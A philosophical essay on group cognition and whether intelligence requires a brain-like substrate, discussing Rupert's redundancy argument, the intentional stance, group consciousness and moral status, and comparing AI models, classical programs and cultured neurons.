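Some philosophers who argue for group cognition rely on a test by William Wimsatt. A property of a whole is just the sum of its parts' contributions if it stays the same when we swap similar parts, changes smoothly when we add or remove some, survives when we take the whole apart and reassemble it, and doesn't depend on the parts helping or hindering one another. The weight of a bag of apples meets all four conditions, but the performance of a team that has learned to assemble radios does not. Theiner points out in *How to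 Argue for Group Cognition* (2012), his online debate with Huebner, that members specialise, so swapping them hurts performance and losing one expert can make it collapse. People who trained together also do better than people who trained separately before forming a team.

In another experiment, people in a network each had to pick a colour that none of their neighbours had. How quickly they succeeded depended on the shape of the network, and groups finished faster when members could see only their immediate neighbours than when they could see more of the network.

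These results show that nobody can predict what a group will do from a list of its members' abilities. They don't refute Rupert, because his explanation includes the members' interactions as well as their thoughts. Ludwig makes the same point with an orchestra. Its performance is not a sum of solo performances, but it doesn't require an extra musician.

Theiner and colleagues argue more directly that if a group works on a task by a process we would call cognitive if it happened in someone's head, then the group is carrying out that cognitive process. They call this the social parity principle. Ludwig replies that the principle depends on what "process" means. If it means only turning the same inputs into the same outputs, the principle is false, because the steps in between matter to whether a system is intelligent. If it includes those steps, we have to know already that they are cognitive,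 and imagining them inside a head does not help.

His reply is strong against anyone who relies on the principle alone, but a middle way is to compare systems by the steps psychologists already use to identify an ability. For memory, Theiner and colleagues list storing information from experience, accessing it later and using it to handle related situations better. Ludwig objects that in a radio team, individual members do the storing and using, which raises the redundancy problem again.

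### Would the same argument dissolve a brain?

Critics of Rupert say that his argument would make a person's beliefs as redundant as Microsoft's, since neurons and their signals could in principle explain everything a person does. Falandays and colleagues place the human brain at one end of a range of collectives because its parts have become exceptionally dependent on one another. The reasoning that reduces a colony to its ants seems to reduce a person to her neurons too.

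Rupert has two answers. First, each of us has first-person evidence of having thoughts, even if we are often wrong about which thoughts caused our behaviour. This is an independent reason to believe in individual minds, so the first premise does not eliminate them. Second, his razor applies only within a single kind of explanation. Psychologists already attribute intentions to the people who hired Sally, so an intention of Microsoft's would be one more item of the same kind and would explain nothing further. Neuroscientists do not attribute intentions to neurons, so a person's intention does not duplicate anything. It also picks out a pattern that would be awkward to describe in neuroscientific terms, because many different arrangements of firing neurons could amount to the same intention.

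So it does matter that neurons have no thoughts. A person's belief that Paris is in France cannot be redundant the way Microsoft's intention is, because no neuron believes anything about Paris.

But this answer also limits the argument. Suppose each neuron turned out to have a single thought, that now is the time to fire. Nobody would conclude that people have no beliefs about Paris, since the neurons' thoughts would be about when to fire. A collective's thought is therefore redundant only if its members already have that thought, or thoughts that add up to it. Collectives differ a good deal in how far this is true of them.

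| Collective | What it does | Do members already think it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | hires Sally | yes, the hiring committee does |
| Great tits | match their numbers to the food | no, but each bird matches its own visits |
| Radio team | assembles a radio | in parts, which members know how to combine |
| Rock ants | choose the better of two nests | no, most ants judge only one |

The redundancy argument is convincing for the first two rows, fairly convincing for the third, and weakest for the ants. Rupert could reply that the ants' separate judgements and their recruiting still explain the colony's choice. They do, but neurons also explain a person's choice of house, and Rupert keeps the person's beliefs because they capture a pattern that holds across many different underlying details. A colony's preference is also such a pattern, since it holds for different sets of scouts and held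 when experimenters used doors to stop individual ants from comparing the nests.

Rupert rejects this move. He thinks that relating a higher level to a lower one in this way makes sense between different sciences, such as psychology and neuroscience, but only causes confusion within the science of cognition. This seems the weakest part of his case, because it depends on where we draw the boundaries between sciences. If "accept this nest" and "choose between nests" are different enough kinds of process, we don't have to count them as duplicates.

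Theiner adds that philosophers who want to save individual beliefs from redundancy must explain how a belief and the neurons beneath it can both be causes, and that whatever explanation they accept should also work for groups. One option is to say that group states explain what groups do and individual states explain what individuals do, though he admits that the two kinds of explanation compete again once the members' interactions count as part of the group state. Another is to say that the same event can matter under two descriptions, as when one woman raising her hand to vote is also a committee reaching its decision.

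### A defender who accepts most of the objection

Huebner defends group minds but agrees with Rupert that we should accept them only where they add to an explanation. *Macrocognition* (2014) rules out a group mind in three situations, one of which is when an organisation serves the goals of a few powerful people. According to Wringe's review, Huebner excludes the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because its structure served the goals of its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer.

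Huebner also excludes behaviour that arises from simple rules that individuals follow, as when termites build a nest, and groups that do nothing more sophisticated than their members. He puts stock markets in the last category. When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, traders sold shares in four companies that had helped to build and launch it. Three of the four recovered somewhat during the day, but Morton Thiokol, which had made the part that failed, kept falling. The journalist James Surowiecki described this as a judgement by the market. Huebner says the traders' own judgements explain it.

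The remaining groups have specialists who each handle a narrow part of a problem and pass on partial results, which the group combines into something more complex. Huebner's examples are crime scene investigation teams and some large collaborations in particle physics, such as those at CERN. Such a collaboration can also be wrong about the world and has ways of catching its mistakes, which is relevant to Fred Adams's requirement that real cognition be able to misrepresent. Huebner counts a honeybee colony as a minimal mind, without beliefs or intentions. It is not obvious why bees qualify and termites do not, since a bee swarm's choice also results from rules that individual scouts follow.

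In his debate with Theiner, Huebner wrote that individualist arguments about cognition usually win. Theiner suggested that if people can't agree on the word "cognition", researchers could talk about information processing or adaptive problem-solving instead and lose little.

### A mark of the cognitive

Adams and his fellow philosopher Ken Aizawa think this relaxed attitude is a mistake. Without a "mark of the cognitive", a criterion that separates cognitive processes from others, almost anything that contributes to clever behaviour could count as cognitive, including the digestion that keeps a thinker alive. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they propose one essential condition: a cognitive state must have content that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The written word "rain" is about rain only because people use it that way, whereas a person's thought that it is raining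 does not depend on a reader for its meaning.

By this standard a company's files are not cognitive, because their meaning comes from the people who write and read them. Only the thoughts in employees' heads have content of their own. Ludwig applies a similar requirement to problem-solving. In his example, students crossing a lawn each prefer a short route but also find it easier to walk where others have trodden, and together they can wear something close to the shortest network of paths that joins all the buildings. Mathematicians find that problem hard, but Ludwig says the walkers haven't solved it, because neither they nor the group ever represented it as a problem, just as he wouldn't have solved the problem of how to pay his mortgage if he stumbled on a chest of treasure.

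The problem with this mark is that there is no agreed account of how brain states get content of their own. One influential answer, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is that a state means what evolution or learning has shaped it to track. On this account, a bee's dance means that there is food or a nest site in a certain place, even if no human interprets it. The number of scouts gathered at a site might likewise mean, to the swarm, that the site is good, and this content would be false if the swarm chose a poor site. Adams and Aizawa's condition may therefore exclude company files but admit a beehive. Ludwig's stricter condition would exclude slime moulds and most other living things along with the walkers, which is a serious drawback for anyone who accepts James's definition of intelligence.

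### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what an observer is doing when she says that something has a goal. We can predict a falling stone from physics and an alarm clock from its design. To predict a chess computer, it's easiest to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and goals, in the only sense in which anything has them. Levin and Resnik's test for goals, mentioned earlier, closely resembles this idea.

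The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen has used this view to argue that organisations are believers. We predict what a company will do from what it wants and knows, often when we can't name a single employee. But we can describe almost anything in this way. Dennett's example was a lectern, which we could say stays where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world. If goals are only a way of describing things, the intelligence seems to depend on the observer, and the ownership test rules that out.

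Dennett replied that the lectern does not qualify, because we can predict its behavior just as well without attributing desires to it. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he added that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. A string of 1,000 digits that repeats 01 can be described in five words ("repeat 01 five hundred times"), but a random string has no such short description. Whether a short description exists does not depend on whether anyone looks for it. A company's goals would be real in this sense if "it wants to enter the Indian market" could reliably replace a long list of facts about thousands of employees.

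This answers the charge that the goals are invented, but it does not settle whose goals they are. Huebner thinks the stance alone is too coarse to distinguish a group with a mind from a crowd whose members' separate attitudes add up. In her review of *Macrocognition*, Tollefsen replies that it looks coarse only because philosophers reduce it to single predictions. She suggests that if a court kept asking a company for the reasons behind its conduct, the answers would stop making sense where the company had no unified point of view. This is a useful check on consistency, but a firm that just obeys its founder would pass it easily. An investigator would also need to see whether the firm kept its goals, and its ways of reaching them, after the founder left.

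### Why this is not about consciousness

The two sides mostly agree that groups have no experiences. Rupert writes about cognitive states rather than mental states in general because the case against group minds would be too easy if a mind had to be conscious. Theiner and colleagues, on the other side, say that consciousness does not seem to carry over to groups, although problem-solving does. Three well-known philosophical papers ask whether a group could be conscious.

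In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block imagined that the government of China persuades its people, then about a billion, to imitate one human mind for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and follows a simple rule about which signals to send in response to which others. Together they control an artificial body. Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in linking a system's inputs, outputs and other states. If functionalism is true, the nation should feel pain when somebody pricks the body's finger. Block strongly doubted that it would, and he counted this against functionalism.

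A functionalist can answer that a lump of neurons doesn't look like something that feels pain either. Block accepted this but said we have overriding evidence in our own case, because we know we have experiences. Rupert's answer to the parity reply appeals to the same kind of first-person knowledge. Block's nation is also imaginary. No real country organises its people to copy a brain, so the example does not bear directly on whether France or Microsoft is conscious.

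Eric Schwitzgebel's *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) argues from materialism, the view that everything, including minds, is made of matter. Materialists usually think that people and rabbits are conscious because their matter is organised in a way that processes a great deal of information, monitors itself and responds flexibly to its surroundings. The United States does these things too. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, it counts and taxes them, and it responds to threats at its borders.

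The obvious objection to the idea that a country could be conscious is that its parts are physically separate. Schwitzgebel answers by imagining two alien species. One has limbs that can detach and keep thinking together by exchanging light signals. The other has heads full of insects that together do the work of neurons. If these creatures talked and behaved as we do, he says, it would be prejudice to deny that they were conscious just because of their anatomy. His conclusion depends on materialism being true, so a reader who finds it absurd can treat it as a reason to doubt materialism.

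Another objection is that a conscious being cannot have conscious beings as parts. Hilary Putnam proposed a rule like this in the 1960s, partly to avoid having to say that a swarm of bees feels pain. Block found it arbitrary. He imagined someone whose body gradually comes to be made of matter that behaves exactly like ordinary matter but is controlled from inside by tiny intelligent creatures. He saw no reason to think that the person would stop being conscious. Even if they reject Putnam's rule, though, materialists do not know which kinds of organisation produce consciousness, so they can accept everything Schwitzgebel says about how the United States is organised and still doubt that this is the right kind.

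Christian List, who defended group agency with Pettit, argues in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) that groups probably are not conscious. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system contains as a whole beyond what its parts contain separately. According to the theory, when systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, while two colleagues in conversation exchange a few words a second. Individual brains are therefore far more integrated than the group, so under the theory they are conscious and the group is not.

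List presents this as a tentative argument, and it depends on the theory, which many neuroscientists reject. According to the theory, if engineers connected people's brains densely enough, the combined system would become conscious and the separate people would cease to exist.

### What follows for moral status

Something has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Many philosophers think that this requires consciousness, because a being that feels nothing cannot suffer or enjoy anything. If they are right, Block's example means that a group could do everything an intelligent person does and still have no welfare to protect. Schwitzgebel's conclusion would mean that a country might have interests beyond those of its citizens, and that breaking it up peacefully might harm it even if every citizen benefited. No one knows how to find out what is good for such a being or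 how much weight its interests should get. List argues, by contrast, that if a corporation has no conscious experience, its legal rights are justified only by what they do for people.

Some philosophers deny that moral status requires consciousness. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that a being with preferences and plans of its own could have moral status even if it felt nothing. On that view, the redundancy argument would have moral consequences, because it matters whether a company's goals are its own or its members'. Passing a test of intelligence would still not be enough for moral status, because a system can be good at reaching an outcome by several routes without caring whether it gets there.

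List and Pettit hold that a well-organised group can be morally responsible for what it does, because it can recognise reasons and act on them. On their view, a court could justly blame both an oil company and the managers who cut corners for a spill, without assuming that the company felt guilty or was distressed by the fine.

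## Has intelligence ever been recognised without a brain-like substrate?

Because companies and ant colonies contain brains, they leave open whether intelligence can exist without one. A sceptic can argue that it cannot:

1. Every system that people widely accept as intelligent runs on a brain or on something modelled on one.
2. If intelligence could run on other substrates, somebody would by now have found a case that most people accept.
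3. So intelligence probably cannot run on other substrates.

Similar reasoning persuades most people that there is no monster in Loch Ness. Nobody has proved it, but people have looked for a long time and a large animal would be hard to miss. The argument about intelligence therefore depends on how well people have searched. It also depends on what "modelled on" a brain means, especially for AI.

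### What AI did in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which is about prime numbers, in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose that every whole number $x$ above 1 had a $1/\ln(x)$ chance of being prime. There would then be about 78,627 primes up to a million on average. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. Under the hypothesis, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million. The paper's title is ironic, since "stochastic parrots" is a dismissive phrase for language models from 2021.

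The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. So mathematicians accepted the proof before any of them could follow it. A written version would fill about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

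On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which it credited to an internal Claude model. A rotation of ordinary space always leaves one line in place, the axis it turns around. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must also leave some smaller part in place. The model constructed one that does not. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample*, Go Check Yourself (2026) reran the proof through three independent checkers, which all passed it.

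Marcus's *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) calls the Riemann result amazing but argues that current AI could not have achieved it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. This is a reasonable use of the ownership test, but the test applies less well to the results OpenAI published in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results, 63% of them full solutions, from about 4,000 open problems. Almost all came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

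AI's abilities also extend beyond proofs. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, the former physicist von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to complete a calculation in particle theory that researchers knew how to do in principle but that he expected to be too hard in practice. Claude completed it within a month.

### How much is an artificial network like a brain?

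These models are neural networks. The idea goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple units that fire when their inputs add up to enough. An artificial neuron still works in much the same way:

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

- $x_i$ are the signals that arrive.
- $w_i$ is the weight, or strength, of the connection that carries each signal. A negative weight makes the neuron less active.
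- $f$ is a simple rule, such as passing on positive totals and replacing negative ones with zero.
- $y$ is the signal that the neuron sends on.

Suppose an artificial neuron receives signals of 1 and 0.5 through connections with weights of 0.8 and −0.4. It passes on the weighted sum, 0.6. If the right answer is 1, the training program adjusts each weight in proportion to the error, 0.4, and to the signal that came through it. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises to 1.0 and the second to −0.3, and the same signals now give 0.85. In a network with many layers, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the final error.

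| | Brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | synapses of varying strength, about 100 trillion in a person | numerical weights, up to trillions |
| Signals | electrical spikes, whose timing can matter, and many chemicals | numbers that pass from layer to layer |
| Learning | local changes at synapses, throughout life | backpropagation in training, after which the weights usually stay fixed |
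| Experience | perhaps 100 million words by the age of 20, plus sight, touch and movement | trillions of words, often with images and practice tasks |
| Power | about 20 watts | hundreds of watts for each of many chips |
| Material | living cells | silicon |

Language models and brains are most alike in having a huge number of weighted connections that change with experience. Even the arrangement of these connections has moved away from the brain that inspired it, since most language models use the transformer, a design that engineers at Google published in 2017 for translating text.

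If "modelled on a brain" refers to the material, AI refutes the first premise, because chips contain no cells. If it refers to the organisation, the premise holds but supports only a much weaker conclusion, that intelligence needs many units joined by adjustable connections, which things without neurons might also have. In the ecosystem model described earlier, the links between species changed by a rule of the same form as Hebb's rule for neurons. A sceptic who counts a computer chip as brain-like would have to explain why a real ecosystem that worked this way would not be.

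Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different physical systems can perform it. In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) distinguish this from substrate independence, which means that a function does not depend on any specific structure, material or medium. They say that computation has both properties and argue that cognition does too.

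It is not obvious when two systems perform a function in different ways. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull a cork in the same way, because the choice of metal makes no difference to how they work, whereas a corkscrew with a different mechanism would pull it in a different way. By this standard, a neural network on silicon might work in the same way as a brain, with only the material changed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that one mental state seems to have many physical forms because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. An octopus and a person may both feel "pain" in very different brains, but their pains may also differ when described in as much detail as their brains. Whether a system counts as "brain-like" also depends on the level of detail, since Claude is like a brain if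 both are described coarsely enough, and even two people's brains differ when described finely enough.

Language models learned from text that people wrote, so the sceptic can also argue that their intelligence comes from brains, whatever they run on. Learning from human text probably explains much of their breadth. But the objection does not apply to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Having been taught by others also does not disqualify anyone under the ownership test.

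### Programs without neural networks

A program with no neural network, such as Deep Blue, would be a better counterexample. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and rated them with a formula that its engineers had written and tuned. In three minutes it could examine about 36 billion positions, while a grandmaster who considers two a second would examine 360.

EQP, a theorem-proving program, is a stronger candidate. William McCune wrote it at Argonne National Laboratory, and in 1996 it proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. It searched for about eight days, deriving one equation from another until it reached a proof.

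Few people call either program intelligent. The computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that people tend to treat intelligence as whatever machines have not yet done, and this habit may explain some of the reluctance. But the programs also do badly on several of the five tests.

| Program | Neural network? | Learning test | Generality test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | no | no | no | weak, since engineers supplied the chess knowledge |
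| EQP | no | no | only problems that people state as equations | partly, since nobody knew the proof |
| AlphaZero | yes | yes | three board games, learned separately | mostly yes |
| Claude | yes | yes, in training | wide | yes for some results, shared for the Riemann proof |

The absence of neurons does not explain these verdicts, because a neural network that could only play chess would also fail on generality. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof, which makes them more reliable checkers than any mathematician. Nobody thinks the programs are intelligent, because they only check steps that something else has chosen.

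A sceptic could reply that it is no coincidence that programs without neural networks are the narrow ones. From the 1950s to the 1980s, many AI researchers tried to build general intelligence out of explicit rules and symbols. They had money and talent, but the useful programs they produced had narrow abilities. Breadth came only when others trained very large neural networks. This is good evidence for the sceptic, because researchers seriously tried an alternative. But it is stronger evidence against writing rules by hand than against other substrates. Neural networks also learned from examples and ran on much faster chips, and hardly anyone has spent comparable sums on a learning system of a completely different design.

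### How much does the lack of other cases count?

The second premise depends on how likely people would be to recognise a real case. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

$$\text{belief afterwards} = \frac{q\,(1-d)}{q\,(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

- $q$ is how strongly someone believes beforehand that a real case exists.
- $d$ is the probability that, if one exists, people would have accepted it by now.

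The formula assumes that nobody accepts a false case. If someone starts at even odds ($q = 0.5$), the lack of an accepted case changes their belief as follows:

| Chance that people would have accepted a real case | Belief that one exists |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 44% |

Nobody has measured $d$, but it must vary between candidates. It is probably high for software, because millions of people use programs every day and companies are keen to advertise clever ones. It is much lower for forests. If a forest takes 50 years to respond to a disturbance, 20 consecutive trials would take 1,000 years, whereas a rat can do 20 trials in an afternoon. An experiment on the whole Earth would have no second planet to use as a control.

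Psychologists and zoologists also designed most tests for animals that move around and respond within minutes. Rouleau and Levin think people are moderately good at recognising intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds, and poor at recognising it elsewhere. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* gives the example of a newt's kidney tubule, whose wall is normally formed by eight to ten cells. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer of them build the same tube, and when the cells are enormous, a single one bends round on itself to leave a hole in the middle. Nobody watching a newt would notice that the mechanism had changed while the outcome stayed the same.

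Some of the difficulty is vocabulary. Rouleau and Levin object that biologists say "learning" for animals and "adaptation" for slime moulds even when the measurements look alike. The distinction is sometimes justified, as when a drinker's liver adapts to alcohol without learning. But if researchers reserved the word "intelligence" for things with brains, $d$ would be zero for everything else, and the lack of accepted cases would not be evidence against intelligence in those things.

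Better tests can change what people accept as intelligent. Bumblebees have fewer than a million neurons, against about 86 billion in a person. Nautilus' *The Small But Mighty Brains of Bumblebees* (2026) describes bees that rolled a ball and climbed on it to reach nectar, in an enclosure too cramped for them to fly. Experimenters who tested bees only on flowers would not have seen this.

The two premises are also in tension. Someone who denies that Claude is intelligent, even after the Riemann proof, protects the first premise by setting a very high standard. A slime mould or a colony would have almost no chance of being accepted as intelligent by that standard, so $d$ is low and the second premise fails. Someone who sets a lower standard and accepts Claude has to defend the first premise by relying on Claude's likeness to a brain.

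Even a high $d$ would not show that other substrates are incapable of intelligence, because one might be able to support it even though nothing on Earth has ever used it that way. Suppose that, if such intelligence is possible, there is an even chance that a case would have arisen by now and a 0.9 chance that people would have accepted it. The combined probability is then 0.45, and the lack of any recognised case lowers belief that other substrates can support intelligence only from 50% to about 35%.

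### What neurons are good at

Diffusion is slow over long distances, which may be a physical reason why brains have had so little competition. Many cells communicate by releasing molecules that diffuse to their neighbours, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule that crosses a cell 10 micrometres wide in a tenth of a second needs about 28 hours to diffuse one centimetre and nearly four months to diffuse ten. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal ten centimetres in about a millisecond.

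Animals also send signals with hormones, but blood carries a hormone throughout the body, while a nerve fibre delivers its signal to particular cells. A typical neuron connects to thousands of others, some of them far away. Those connections can change strength within seconds, and new ones can grow within days. An animal with such a system can try out many responses in its lifetime and keep the ones that work.

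Computers have the same advantages. Signals in a chip travel faster than in any nerve, software can connect any unit to any other, and a program can change a weight almost instantly. That may be why the first serious rival to brains was a computer rather than another living system, such as a forest. A company can send a message around the world at once, but its members still take in only a few words a second, and a reorganisation takes months. These comparisons suggest that speed, long-range connections and easy rewiring matter more to intelligence than being alive. They also give a reason, beyond the lack of accepted cases, to expect most systems without these features to be less intelligent, or at least much slower.

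### Neurons in a dish

Neurons on a chip are made of the same material as a brain but lack its organisation. In 2022 Brett Kagan and his team at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported an experiment with about 800,000 human or mouse brain cells on a grid of electrodes. The electrodes signalled the position of the ball in the video game Pong, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, predictable stimulus after a hit and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Rallies grew longer within five minutes, but not in cultures that received no feedback.

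Cortical Labs, which now sells such devices, says on its website that the neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong". The scientific paper also used the word "sentience", which the team defined as responding to sensory signals through adaptive internal processes. Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in 2023 that the data did not support this language. Rouleau and Levin think critics like these apply a double standard, because Kagan's team had defined its terms.

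A later experiment makes the Pong result harder to interpret. In 2024 Vincent Strong and colleagues at the University of Reading connected the game to a soft gel that contains no cells. The gel's hit rate improved by up to 10% with practice, because moving ions left a trace of past stimulation in it. So either the gel has some of the same ability as the neurons, or a small improvement at Pong is poor evidence of intelligence.

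*Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) describes work at the University of Bristol with organoids, millimetre-wide clumps of human brain tissue. Researchers identified Braille characters from the tissue's electrical responses with up to 83% accuracy when they combined several organoids. But a conventional program has to interpret those responses, so a fair test would also give the program the touch sensor's signal directly, to see whether the tissue adds anything.

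Reports that living neurons beat AI need similar care. Antipov (2026), in *Живые нейроны обошли ИИ на 25%. Для победы пришлось перебрать 1296 настроек*, a Russian news report, says neurons outperformed an AI program by 25% after a search through 1,296 settings. If every setting were equally good, chance alone would put the best score more than three standard deviations above the average, so the lead means little unless the winning setting kept it in fresh trials. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, points out that the human brain uses far less power than AI, but that comparison is for a whole brain. A dish of neurons lacks the brain's organisation and needs equipment to keep it alive.

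A bumblebee is a better comparison for the dish. It has about as many neurons as Kagan's culture, and it can learn to open puzzle boxes, while the culture got somewhat better at one simple game. The comparison is rough because the bee also has a body and a lifetime of experience. Still, similar numbers of neurons give very different results depending on how they are organised, which weakens the version of the sceptic's argument that relies on the material.

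### What an accepted counterexample would look like

A convincing counterexample would have no neurons, no network modelled on them and no person making its decisions. It would also have to solve problems that nobody had prepared it for, preferably ones whose answers anyone can check, since being checkable made the Riemann proof hard to dismiss. The most likely candidate is another program. If a learning system built on quite different principles proved a theorem that mathematicians had long wanted, and then did well at physics and unfamiliar games, few people would refuse to call it intelligent because it lacked artificial neurons.

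Living tissue would need a different task. Skin cells, for example, might learn an arbitrary link between two signals that no ancestor had encountered, then use it to get round an obstacle, at any speed. Several laboratories would have to replicate the result. Sceptics would also have to say in advance what they count as brain-like. Otherwise, they could find units with adjustable connections in the successful tissue and conclude that it had been modelled on a brain.
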